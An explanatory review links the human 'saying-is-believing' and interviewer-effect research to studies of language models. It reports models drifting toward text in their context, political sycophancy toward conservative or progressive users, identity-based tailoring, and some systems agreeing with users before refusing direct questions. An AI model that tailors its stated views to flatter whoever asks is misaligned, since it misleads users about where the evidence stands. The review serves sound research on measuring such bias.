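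Recall averaged +0.66 when the listener who liked James had succeeded and −0.01 when the listener who disliked him had succeeded. The order of the messages made no significant difference. Since everyone had written both a favourable and an unfavourable message, the difference in recall came from what they heard afterwards about who had understood them. The gap is about 0.43 standard deviations, roughly a third of the gap in Cologne. A randomly chosen speaker from the favourable group would have a more favourable memory than one from the other group about 62 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

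However, participants whose disapproving listener succeeded recalled James neutrally rather than unfavourably. Pinelli and colleagues suggest that people prefer to share a view with someone who likes the person in question, as an earlier experiment had found. The study had no group that heard nothing about either listener, so it is hard to tell whether the disapproving listener made memories less favourable or had no influence.

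The tone of the messages did not explain the result either. In earlier experiments with one listener, the listener's attitude affected the speaker's memory through the message, but here the estimated effect through the message was zero. Pinelli and colleagues propose that two contradictory messages cancel out, leaving the speaker uncertain and ready to accept the view of whichever listener understood her. They did not measure trust, though, and they acknowledge that the news that a listener had understood the speaker might simply have brought that listener's view to mind. Higgins and colleagues found in 2007 that a group of three like-minded listeners could bias a speaker's memory without any message, so tailoring a message may be only one way this bias arises.

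A week later, 109 of the participants recalled the passages again online, and the effect no longer appeared. Their recollections correlated only weakly (0.26) with those from the laboratory. The bias may still have lasted the week, since a test with 109 people would miss an effect of the original size about four times in ten. Even so, the result contrasts with the two-week result from 1978, when speakers had tuned to only one listener. An earlier study by McCann and colleagues also had speakers tune to two opposed listeners. A week later, the speakers' attitudes toward the person leaned toward the more recent listener's, but the researchers did not test memory of the original information. For the councillor, hearing from both sides may limit how long either version lasts, but she will not have that protection if nearly all her visitors are shop owners.

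### How far to trust the effect

Audience tuning is easy to produce. The memory bias has also appeared when people described small groups or filmed behaviour, and when they gave eyewitness accounts. In one eyewitness study, students retold an incident to a listener who had an opinion of the suspects, and their own memories and judgements shifted more toward that opinion when the listener had a similar academic background.

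The samples have mostly been small. Echterhoff and his co-authors expected an effect of 1.2 standard deviations in their Cologne experiments and calculated that 64 people would be enough to detect it. Dividing those people by the listener's attitude and by success or group left about 16 in each condition. The basic effect was large enough to show up clearly, but the claims about when it disappears depend on comparing one small difference with another, and in both experiments those comparisons only moderately cleared the usual threshold for significance. The evidence is stronger because the same pattern appeared with money, caricature, blunt instructions, out-group listeners and high-status listeners. But many of these studies use similar materials and come from overlapping teams that include Echterhoff or Higgins.

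*How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* (2021) studied large audiences, like those for online reviews, and found that the audience's attitude had no significant effect on messages, recall or impressions across all participants. Speakers tuned their messages and formed biased impressions only when they thought the audience shared a view and was trustworthy. The paper attributes the lack of an overall effect to audiences that seemed disunited and untrustworthy. That fits the theory, but it also means that listeners often won't reshape speakers' memories.

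*The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (Yin and Liu, 2025) reports a far larger effect than any other study. The 70 students analysed, all in Tianjin, each described one person by typing and another face to face, then recalled the original text after a three-minute task. The listener's attitude accounted for 89 percent of the variance in recall that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. This is equivalent to a gap of about five and a half standard deviations between the two groups, whereas the average difference in height between men and women is roughly two. The corresponding figure for the descriptions was lower, at 65 percent, which is odd if the description is what distorts the memory. The data are not public because participants did not agree to share them. The study gives some evidence that the effect occurs in China and in live conversation,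 but its numbers are too extreme to use for estimating the effect's size.

Yin and Liu also found that a disapproving listener distorted students' recall more when they typed, while an approving listener distorted it more when they spoke face to face. Students' answers to questionnaires on shared reality did not explain this difference. The face-to-face listener, who was working for the experimenters, could nod or frown, so those students had more cues to the listener's attitude than a remark about it.

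Nobody seems to have run a large preregistered replication, with predictions and analysis fixed before data collection, in the nearly five decades since the original experiment. Until someone does, Pinelli and colleagues' 0.43 is probably a safer guide to the size of the effect than the Cologne figure of 1.2, because their study had more than twice as many participants and its data are public. However, their study also used two listeners and included some plainly favourable or unfavourable passages, and either difference could have weakened the bias.

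The finding depends on ambiguous material, which limits how far it extends to politics. Masi et al. (2026) still say that the shift toward the audience's view happens when information about the person is ambiguous. The theory requires this, because a speaker who already knows what to think doesn't need the listener's opinion. Plenty of political material is ambiguous. The councillor's research on the minimum wage found gains for most workers and lost hours for some, and she could come to remember it as mainly about the gains or mainly about the lost hours. But she is much less likely to misremember whether the council voted for the rise.

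## Whether a language model comes to hold what it has said

People's views can shift toward a message they have tuned to a listener, although in the experiments this mostly did not happen when they tuned it for money. Whether a language model shifts in a similar way depends on whether one looks at its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, or at its context window, the text it is working from at that moment. Its answers depend on both. The context window includes everything the model and the user have written in the conversation so far.

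Three effects could look like a language model coming to believe what it has said. Suppose an assistant tells the shop owner that raising the minimum wage is a mistake. That answer stays in the context window and may make later answers more consistent with it until the conversation ends. If the assistant has a memory feature, some record of the exchange may carry over to the owner's next conversation. If the developer trains the model on answers like this one, the weights change, and the shop worker may get a different answer too. A change in the weights can affect every user for as long as the model is in service.

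### An essay about Putin

Social psychologists have long asked people to argue for something they oppose and then measured whether their views move, a procedure called induced compliance. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. The larger of their two studies had 900 runs. In each run, GPT-4o wrote an essay praising Vladimir Putin, an essay criticising him or a neutral essay. The researchers ordered a particular kind of essay in half the runs, and in the other half they told GPT-4o that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. They then announced an unrelated task and asked GPT-4o to rate Putin on four seven-point questions, giving its true view regardless of what it had just written.

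GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay it had written. Ratings after favourable and hostile essays differed by 1.76 standard deviations (calculated across all the ratings) when the researchers assigned the essay, and by 2.32 when GPT-4o had apparently chosen it. So about three quarters of the larger gap appeared without any choice. Lehr and colleagues call the effects enormous by human standards, but that comparison is doubtful because the usual measure of effect size divides the gap by the variation within each group, and repeated runs of one model presumably vary less than different people do.

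A model predicts each word from the words before it, so a page of praise for Putin makes more praise likely. Lehr and colleagues accepted that this might explain the shift after GPT-4o was ordered to write an essay, but argued that it could not explain why the shift was larger when the model appeared to have a choice. They also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays, and found that differences in quality did not account for the effect of choice. In their interpretation, GPT-4o has something that works like a human self, at least as a point of reference for keeping its answers consistent.

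Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, replied that the words offering a choice are also in the context window, and that small changes of wording often have large effects on models for no reason a person would recognise. They also repeated the first of the two studies with a new condition in which the user supplied the essay, and the model's ratings still shifted toward the essay's position. Receiving someone else's essay is not inconsistent with one's own views, so dissonance cannot explain that shift.

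However, Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between chosen and ordered essays, which matters most to the original argument. Lehr made this point in the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), granting that positive text about Putin should lead to more positive text but saying that this does not explain the effect of choice. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues also reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person, since they had claimed only that it mimics dissonance. They present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence.

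Cummins and colleagues are probably right about most of the shift, since it appeared when the model was given no choice and even when it wrote nothing. The extra shift under choice is real but hard to interpret. It was much clearer for favourable essays than for hostile ones, and Lehr and colleagues attribute this difference to the choice wording making ratings of Putin slightly more favourable in general. Dissonance theory does not explain that general rise, which looks like the unexplained sensitivity to wording that Cummins and colleagues describe. One could test this by offering the model a choice and then giving it an essay someone else had written. If the extra shift still appeared, the wording would be responsible.

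### Choice in human experiments

The argument for a humanlike self also assumes that people change their views more when they choose to write the essay. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, which recruited 4,898 participants. Its design was based on a 1983 experiment that had ten people in each group and reported a difference of 2.4 standard deviations. Most of the students wrote arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees. Experimenters reminded some of them that they could refuse and told the others to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into.

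On a nine-point scale, students who wrote in favor of the unpopular policy moved toward it by 1.00 point when they had a choice and by 0.97 when they did not. Those who wrote about something else moved by 0.47. Arguing for the policy therefore had a modest effect, and choice had almost none, although students reminded of their freedom reported feeling much freer.

Defenders of the theory pointed to that last measure. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones noted that the group without an explicit choice still rated its freedom near the middle of the scale, perhaps high enough to produce dissonance. Eddie Harmon-Jones is also a co-author of the GPT-4o study. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer when writing for the policy changed their attitudes more. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in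 *When Replication Fails*, replied for the replication team that nine earlier studies had reported even more perceived freedom in their low-choice groups, yet researchers had still read them as support for the theory. They added that students with strong views might both feel less free and change their attitudes less, which would produce the correlation in the reanalysis without dissonance.

This doesn't refute dissonance theory, as the replication team says. Students who argued against their own views did report more discomfort and conflict. But those who felt it most ended up less favourable to the policy, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments.

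GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice matches what cognitive dissonance theory predicts about people better than it matches how people behaved in the largest test. GPT-4o may have learned the pattern from descriptions of it. Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that cognitive dissonance is not known to be embedded in language the way group biases are, but Vaidis and colleagues observe that most psychology textbooks discuss the theory. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o learned the effect from such descriptions, but that would explain the result without assuming that the model has a self.

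Language models do not show dissonance effects in every setting. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 play participants in three classic experiments, including one in which a person does a dull task and then agrees to tell someone else it was enjoyable. The plain model showed no attitude change in any of them. Its simulated participants changed their attitudes only when the researchers made the model work through the reasoning that a particular theory describes, such as looking for a conflict between attitudes and behaviour and then resolving it. Even then, the researchers had to adjust the scenarios by hand. This does not contradict the GPT-4o result, since both the model and the kind of test were different, but it is evidence against dissonance being a general feature of language models.

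The essay experiments also differ from audience tuning because the requester wanted a certain kind of essay and never expressed an opinion of Putin. A closer test would have a model describe Michael to a listener, as the students in Cologne did, and then tell it whether the listener had recognised him. Learning that the listener had not recognised him nearly erased the students' bias. If a model shifts because of the slanted text in its context window, most of the shift should probably remain after it gets the same news.

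### Longer conversations and reading

An assistant at work accumulates much more text than one essay. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to do, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and about requests that some models refuse, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 percent. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7 percent of cases when the other model tried to persuade it by giving it information.

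Some of these changes may have been reasonable, just as the councillor would be right to reconsider if the shop owner shared his accounts. The changes in the reading experiments are harder to defend. Models read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive material and then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control and abortion. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2 percent of them and GPT-5 on 13.5 percent, generally in the direction of the material. For two of the models, Geng and colleagues then blacked out the sentences most relevant to each question. This did not consistently reduce the shift, so the general slant of the text seems to have mattered more than anything it contained about the question.

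The models' actions changed as well as their stated opinions. Geng and colleagues gave them tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied a position, and after the debates GPT-5's choices had changed in 40.6 percent of cases. A change of opinion during a conversation could therefore affect what an assistant does later in the same session. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, most of the models tested showed unwarranted changes of opinion after only a few messages when speaking as liberals or conservatives. These changes were far more frequent when the models spoke as conservatives.

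These figures may overstate the problem in current models. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* studied a different effect of context, in which a suspect seems guiltier when the incriminating evidence comes last. That effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, but still present. The shifts described here may have shrunk too, but a result about the order of evidence can't establish that.

A councillor who worked like this would agree with the shop owner more and more over an afternoon, then return to her old view by the next morning. That is a problem for the owner, who may take her growing agreement as a sign that his arguments are good. It is still a much smaller problem than if her own belief had shifted and she carried the new belief into her next meeting.

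### Stored memory

Memory features could make the shift last longer, usually without changing the model's weights. The software saves notes about a user or searches earlier conversations, then adds what it retrieves to the context window of the new conversation. The assistant can use a note that the user owns a shop and opposes the minimum-wage rise to tailor its answer again from the first message. A note that the assistant itself called the rise a mistake is closer to the saying-is-believing effect, because the assistant's earlier answer could then influence its next one.

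There is little evidence about whether a language model comes to hold what it has said. Geng and colleagues cite persistent memory as one reason for their study, and describe a user who notices an assistant's moral views drifting from one session to the next. But they measured the shifts straight after each task and left open how long they last. As a simple test, researchers could get an assistant to agree with a user, then ask it the same question in a new conversation, with memory on and with memory off. If they deleted only the notes about the user's opinion and kept those about the assistant's answer, they could see whether the assistant was following the user or its own earlier statement.

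If the effect exists in language models, it would differ from the human one. The councillor has a single memory for everybody she meets, and Pinelli and colleagues suspected that two contradictory messages cancelled each other out in their speakers' minds. An assistant ordinarily keeps the owner's history separate from the worker's, so it could become steadily more committed to one position with the owner and the opposite position with the worker, without either history affecting the other.

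### Training on first-person replies

A change in a language model's weights comes closest to a lasting change of belief. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each training set held about 343 replies, written as if by someone with a particular belief about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The replies hardly ever named the belief.

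The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief, and the researchers took the reply a model rated most probable as its choice. The training covered only immediate thoughts, but the researchers scored the models on other kinds of questions, such as how they would cope with a problem, what they would notice and how they would explain an event. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7 percent of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 31 to 41 percent of the time. Training on neutral replies did not have this effect.

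The models' behaviour also changed. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. Between 44 and 88 percent of this shift remained when the researchers removed the training instructions or told the model that it was a helpful assistant. Wu and colleagues use "belief" for this pattern of responses and make no claim about experience. In that limited sense, the models had come to hold a belief that their training text only implied.

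It also mattered whose words they were. In three of the models, Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences either as the model's own replies or as the thoughts of a man called Sam:

| Model | Rise after training on own replies (points) | Rise after training on Sam's thoughts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 |

This only loosely resembles the human finding that speakers drifted when they had written the message but not when they had only expected to, because Sam's thoughts still produced most of the shift. Saying "I" did not make the difference, since the same sentences spread even less as entries in the model's own thought diary. GPT-4o had also written all the sentences, and they were the model's "own replies" only in that they stood where its answer would normally go.

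### What a political experiment would need

These results do not yet show that a model would come to hold the political answers it gives to please its users. A belief about oneself may behave differently from a view on the minimum wage. More importantly, every reply in a training set came from the same belief, while tailored answers express different views to different users. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the replies with ones from a second belief, the effect of training was less specific to the first belief than when the replacements were neutral. A model trained on answers to shop owners and shop workers might therefore learn only to agree with whoever is asking, without learning either position.

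The risk would be greater if most users leaned the same way. Even then, the user's opinion would usually appear in the training example just before the answer, so the model could learn to give that answer only to people with that opinion. Wu's training examples offered no such cue. Wu's model also learned by imitating fixed examples, whereas preference-based training rewards answers the model itself produced. In the human experiments, paid speakers' memories stayed unbiased, but there is no obvious reason to expect reward to protect a model in the same way, because reward changes its weights.

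An experiment could separate these possibilities as follows:

1. Ask a model a set of policy questions without telling it anything about the user, and record its positions.
2. Have it answer simulated users who state their views, and collect the answers that move toward those views.
3. Train one copy of the model on answers to users who all lean the same way, a second on answers to equal numbers from each side, and a third on answers to users who state no view.
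4. In new conversations, ask each copy the original questions and some related ones that the training left out, first with no information about the user and then with users from each side.

If the first copy's answers to anonymous users moved toward the side it had been agreeing with, including on questions left out of training, it would have come to hold what it said in the same sense as Wu's models. If those answers did not move but the copy agreed more readily with users on both sides, it would only have learned to tailor its answers. The second copy should show whether a balanced set of users prevents a lasting change of position, and whether it reduces agreement with users.

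The researchers could also train another copy on the first copy's answers with the users' opinions deleted. This copy would probably adopt more of the position, because nothing in its training data would link the answers to a user's opinion. The researchers should then repeat the whole procedure with preference-based training, which is closer to how developers shape their assistants. A small version would not need a large laboratory, since Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on two graphics cards.

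## Answers that change with who is asking: survey respondents and language models

To learn whether training has changed a model's political positions, researchers need to know how it answers when it has no information about the user. Survey researchers have long had a similar problem, because a respondent in an interview is always answering a particular person. An interviewer effect is a difference in survey answers caused by the interviewer's perceived identity.

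### What respondents tell different interviewers

In 1968, black and white interviewers asked black residents of Detroit the same questions. Schuman and Converse, who analysed the answers in 1971, found that residents sounded less hostile to white people and less favourable to militant protest when the interviewer was white. Their reports of discrimination and of their own living conditions hardly changed. In 1988, Anderson, Silver and Abramson found a similar difference in American national election surveys, where black respondents expressed warmer feelings toward white people when the interviewer was white. Hatchett and Schuman found in the 1970s that white respondents also adapted, giving more racially tolerant answers to black interviewers.

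An interviewer's religiosity can have the same effect. Blaydes and Gillum (2013), in *Religiosity-of-Interviewer Effects*, studied about 1,200 women in Greater Cairo. Muslim women described themselves as more religious when the interviewer wore a headscarf, while Coptic Christian women described themselves as less attached to Christianity. The effects were largest among younger, poorer and less educated women. Dress may not be the only cue. *Do I Look and Sound Religious?* found that answers also varied with the interviewers' own religious attitudes, and that this effect was no stronger when the interviewer wore a veil. The study did not establish how those attitudes influenced answers, but respondents may have picked up cues from the way the interviewers talked.

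In *Who's Asking?*, Adida, Ferree and Posner (2016) compared the answers that people in 14 African countries gave to interviewers from their own ethnic group with those given to interviewers from other groups. The answers differed systematically, with the widest gaps when the respondent's and interviewer's groups had a history of political conflict, or when either person belonged to the head of state's group. The IDB's *How Can Interviewer Characteristics Skew Survey Responses?* (2025) reports that people are also more likely to endorse traditional views of women when a man interviews them.

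These effects do not appear everywhere. Baseler and Chen (2026), in *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, randomly assigned roughly 900 small-business owners in Uganda to an interviewer they had met before or a new one, and to an interview in person or by phone. Neither familiarity nor interview mode made much difference to most answers, although socially desirable answers were an exception. The review *Interviewer effects in public health surveys* (2010) concludes that interviewer effects are most likely when a question asks about attitudes toward social groups. A shop worker might therefore speak more gently about employers to an interviewer who looks like one, but still give the same answer about how many hours she works.

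### Why respondents do it

The simplest explanation is politeness. Few people want to tell a white stranger in their living room that white people can't be trusted. It fits the Detroit results, since describing one's own housing insults nobody, and it fits the finding that white respondents sounded more tolerant to black interviewers.

Fear would lead respondents to give much the same answers as manners would. *The Direction of Race of Interviewer Effects among African-Americans*, which used a 1984 survey of black Americans, proposed that respondents hid their political beliefs from white interviewers out of fear or intimidation, and reported signs of deference. Fear as well as manners may have influenced the Coptic women in Cairo, who were members of a minority talking to someone who appeared to belong to the majority. Fear should depend on what the interviewer, or whoever sees the answers,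 could do to the respondent. It is a poor explanation of the white respondents' answers, because they had little to fear from a black interviewer in the 1970s.

Neither explanation works well for questions of fact. In *Stereotype Threat and Race of Interviewer Effects in a Survey*, Davis and Silver (2003) gave respondents a quiz on politics, and black respondents got fewer answers right when the interviewer was white. Davis and Silver attribute this to stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse when worry about confirming a bad stereotype of their group takes up their attention. *Stereotype Threat and the Gender Gap in Political Knowledge* reports an experiment with college students that counts against another possibility, that respondents might play dumb out of deference. Men outscored women overall, but women's scores were not reliably different from men's when the researchers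 described the quiz as not sensitive to gender differences, or when a woman asked the questions. Deference to a male interviewer would not explain why the description of the quiz mattered. However, stereotype threat has a mixed record in later replications, which weakens this evidence.

Finally, the interviewer may change what the respondent is thinking about. In a model of survey answers by the political scientists Zaller and Feldman, most people have no ready-made opinion on most issues. They hold considerations on both sides and answer from whichever come to mind. A respondent might think of discrimination when the interviewer is black and of a friendly colleague when the interviewer is white, and would be sincere in both answers. Berinsky, in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, objects that this model leaves out the social side of an interview, in which people may know what they think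 and decide not to say it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by letting respondents see the interviewer but answer in secret. Politeness and fear should have much less influence because the interviewer would never learn the answer, but seeing the interviewer's face could still bring certain thoughts to mind. Private answers should be closer to the truth if respondents are hiding something, but there may be no single true answer to find if they are sincere with each interviewer.

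### What survey researchers do about it

In self-completion, respondents fill in a form or use a tablet themselves. This removes the listener who might take offence, but it requires respondents to read well, and a worried respondent may still wonder who will see their answers.

Researchers can estimate the interviewer effect by assigning interviewers at random and comparing the average answers each group of interviewers gets. If a survey firm instead sends black interviewers mainly to black neighbourhoods, a difference in answers might come from the neighbourhoods. Random assignment doesn't remove the interviewer effect or show which group got truthful answers, and averaging the two sets of answers would give the truth only by chance.

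A list experiment estimates how many people agree with a sensitive statement without asking anyone to say whether they do. A random half of the sample sees, for example, four harmless statements, and the other half sees the same four plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

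The protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 500 people in each half, and counts that typically vary by about one from person to person, the margin of error on that 30 percent is about 12 points either way. Asking all 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about 3 points, which the list experiment could match only with nearly twenty times as many people. *Unbiased and Accurate* (2025) tested another way of asking sensitive questions, the ballot-bag, in a field experiment in Egypt on irregular migration. The ballot-bag estimates closely matched those of a list experiment and varied much less, whereas direct questions gave biased answers.

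### Telling a model that a conservative is asking

Researchers who audit language models for political bias usually give them a fixed questionnaire and place the results on a left–right scale. Most models come out on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked whether this depends on who the model thinks is asking. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as follows:

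1. They put questions from the Political Compass Test, a Pew Research Center political quiz and Pew's opinion surveys to each model, with no introduction.
2. They kept all the questions from the test and the quiz, and the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most.
3. They asked these again under six conditions. One had no introduction. In the others, a sentence presented the asker as a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican, a researcher at a progressive or a conservative think tank, or a university researcher auditing AI.
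4. For each survey question, they measured whether the model's answer was closer to the answers of real Democrats or real Republicans.

The distance in the last step is the average number of points between the model's answer and the group members' answers, divided by the length of the answer scale. Suppose a model says that the minimum wage should rise, rather than stay the same or fall. If 70 percent of Democrats agree, 20 percent want no change and 10 percent want a cut, the distance is (0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 2 = 0.2. If the Republican figures are 20, 30 and 50 percent, the distance is 0.65, so the model is closer to the Democrats.

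With no introduction, the six models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 questions. Adding "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" lowered each model's share by 28 to 62 percentage points, to between 14 and 43 percent, which left all six closer to Republicans on most questions. Five of the six also crossed the midpoint of the Political Compass Test, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed left of the midpoint. Introducing the user as a university researcher changed each model's share by no more than five points.

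When the asker was a progressive Democrat, the share rose to between 85 and 93 percent. Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the models moved eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive. That ratio is fragile because the leftward shift is close to zero. On one of their measures, the shift disappeared when they averaged four repetitions. In percentage points, the difference is several-fold rather than eightfold. The models also had less room to move left.

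A model might also read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that a model committed to the left should have resisted the instruction, whereas the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. This is not a strong argument, because the same pattern would appear if all six models had written what a conservative would say. The think-tank conditions are better evidence. A researcher from the conservative Heritage Foundation who is "studying policy attitudes" has not asked for a conservative answer. The models still moved right, though by less.

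### What the models expect an unknown asker to want

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that part of the models' usual left lean is itself tailoring, because the models assume an unidentified asker wants a left-leaning answer. To test this, they took the 30 most partisan questions and asked the models which option "the person asking this question wants to hear", then asked for the models' own answer. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75 percent of the time and the Republicans' 11 percent. The models named the Democrats' option 87 percent of the time for the progressive asker and 19 percent for the conservative.

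In another test, the models described who was most likely asking. Of 353 descriptions, 94 percent mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. Törnberg and Schimmel note that people often think of academics as left-leaning.

Other results from the same paper cast doubt on this explanation. The models placed the unknown asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint. They may have named the Democrats' option because they rated it the better answer and predicted that anyone would want to hear it. Törnberg and Schimmel also told the models that the asker was an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework or a retiree. If the models lean left to suit an academic, their answers should have moved noticeably right for the retiree. The distance from Democrats grew by only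 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. The models clearly adapt to a declared conservative, but the evidence that their usual lean comes from a guess about who is asking is much weaker. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real under the usual prompts.

### Identity, opinion and wording

People often tell an assistant what they think without naming a party, or mention who they are without giving an opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested identity and opinion separately in 13 models. Each model wrote a comment of up to 200 words on one of 450 short news items, each with evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing view. The prompts included a profile of a political group the user belonged to, an opinion in the user's own voice, both, or neither. Three models, two of them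 among the 13 tested, scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

Every model moved toward the politics of the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The models that moved most in response to identity tended to move least in response to stated opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Kimi K2.5's responses to right-wing and left-wing identities differed by 15.8 points. It moved away from users' stated opinions, with a gap of 5.2 points in the opposite direction, perhaps because it was presenting the other side of the argument. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 4.6 points for identity and 10.3 for opinion. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed how far Kimi moves toward the politics of a user's group.

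When models received both signals, the combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts, not their sum. When the signals conflicted, models sometimes followed the user's identity. Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right for a user from a conservative group who had just argued for a left-wing position, which comes close to ignoring what the person said in favour of a stereotype.

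Stated opinions distorted the comments more visibly than identities did. The share of comments that left out one side's facts or arguments was 9 percent with no information about the user, 20 percent with an identity and 28 percent with an opinion. A user who had mentioned only a group might therefore find the slant harder to notice. However, Fu and colleagues' identity profiles described each group's politics, so the models did not have to guess much. The scores are approximate, since the judges' ratings had a correlation of only 0.63 with human ratings in a check of 100 comments.

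A user's choice of words can change which side of a political debate a language model supports. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten issues in the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked the same question with terms from opposite sides of a debate, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing only the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven models with published weights and in 4.2 percent for the three closed models. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9 percent of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in less than 1 percent.

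Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also built assumptions into questions, for instance by mentioning either pressure on public services or economic growth before asking about immigration. On a five-point scale, answers to questions with opposite premises differed by 1.14 points on average, compared with 0.74 for opposite terms. The premise result is harder to interpret as tailoring, because a model that takes account of growth when a question mentions it may be responding to the content, as a careful person would. In the multiple-choice version, the models were also judging different statements.

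In the last part of the study, the questions stayed the same and the models received a short biography of the user. The open-weight models' answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points, Claude Haiku 5.5's by 0.61 and GPT-6 Luna's by 0.68. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. In the interviewer studies, by contrast, people responded to the interviewer's race or headscarf without hearing a political opinion. It seems to take a more direct political signal to change the models' answers, at least when they receive the information as a list of facts about the user.

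### Conversations about abortion, climate change and pizza

Timoneda's 7,500 conversations came closer to ordinary use. A scripted user chatted for seven turns and revealed a view on the topic without naming a party. The user then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for an answer. On most topics, the users' views ranged over five levels, from strongly on one side to strongly on the other, and another group of users revealed nothing beforehand. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if the system declined to give its own view, even if it set out both sides.

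The six systems behaved very differently on abortion. GPT-5.5 refused to answer only 7 percent of the time. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its average answer ranged from 4.82 to 8.40 depending on the user. It agreed with liberals but gave strong conservatives a compromise. Gemma 4 refused all 900 times. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92 percent of the time and answered almost no one except strong conservatives. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused 76 percent of the time, but the answers it did give ranged from 0.09 to 8.21. Grok 4.3 refused 85 percent of the time. Its answers moved toward conservatives' views when the user was conservative, but its answers to liberals were near or below the middle of the scale.

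Some systems had already agreed with the user before refusing the direct question. By the time the user stated their last opinion, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. A user who received several sympathetic replies before a neutral refusal might reasonably conclude that the system was on their side. Timoneda did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

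Most systems' answers to settled questions changed little with the user. On climate change, the average answers of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral to the most sceptical and the most accepting users differed by less than 0.2 points, and all stayed close to the scientific consensus. Gemma's answers also followed the consensus, but it refused to answer sceptics nearly half the time. Grok scored 9.64 out of 10 with users who had revealed nothing and 6.78 with strong sceptics. Agreement with the user can't explain all of that fall, because Grok also scored lower, at 8.35, with users who strongly accepted the evidence. Every system condemned Nazism, whether the user was sympathetic to it or neutral.

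As a control, Timoneda also asked about pineapple on pizza, and every system moved toward the user's taste. The systems that held back on abortion were therefore capable of tailoring their answers. Timoneda calls this restraint a policy, which fairly describes the behaviour, but we cannot tell from the conversations whether a developer chose it or it emerged from training.

### Why the measurements differ

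Törnberg and Schimmel found that every model followed a conservative asker, and Timoneda found that most systems refused or held firm. The two studies tested different models, but they also measured different things:

| Study | What the model learns about the user | How it answers | Treatment of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and Schimmel | One sentence about identity | One option from a list | Drop unreadable answers |
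| Fu and colleagues | A group profile, an opinion or both | A short comment | Drop from the scores |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | Wording, a premise or a biography | Options and free text | Analyse separately |
| Timoneda | Views revealed in conversation | Free text, under pressure | Count as a result |

A model that must reply with one letter can hardly decline or explain that it depends. Forced choice therefore shows which way a model leans when it has to pick, which it may rarely have to do in ordinary use. Only Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tried both multiple choice and free text on the same models and issues. The open-weight models' answers in the two formats fell on the same side in 70.6 percent of cases. Multiple choice did not consistently exaggerate tailoring. Opposite terms usually had more effect in multiple choice, but opposite premises usually had more effect in free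 text.

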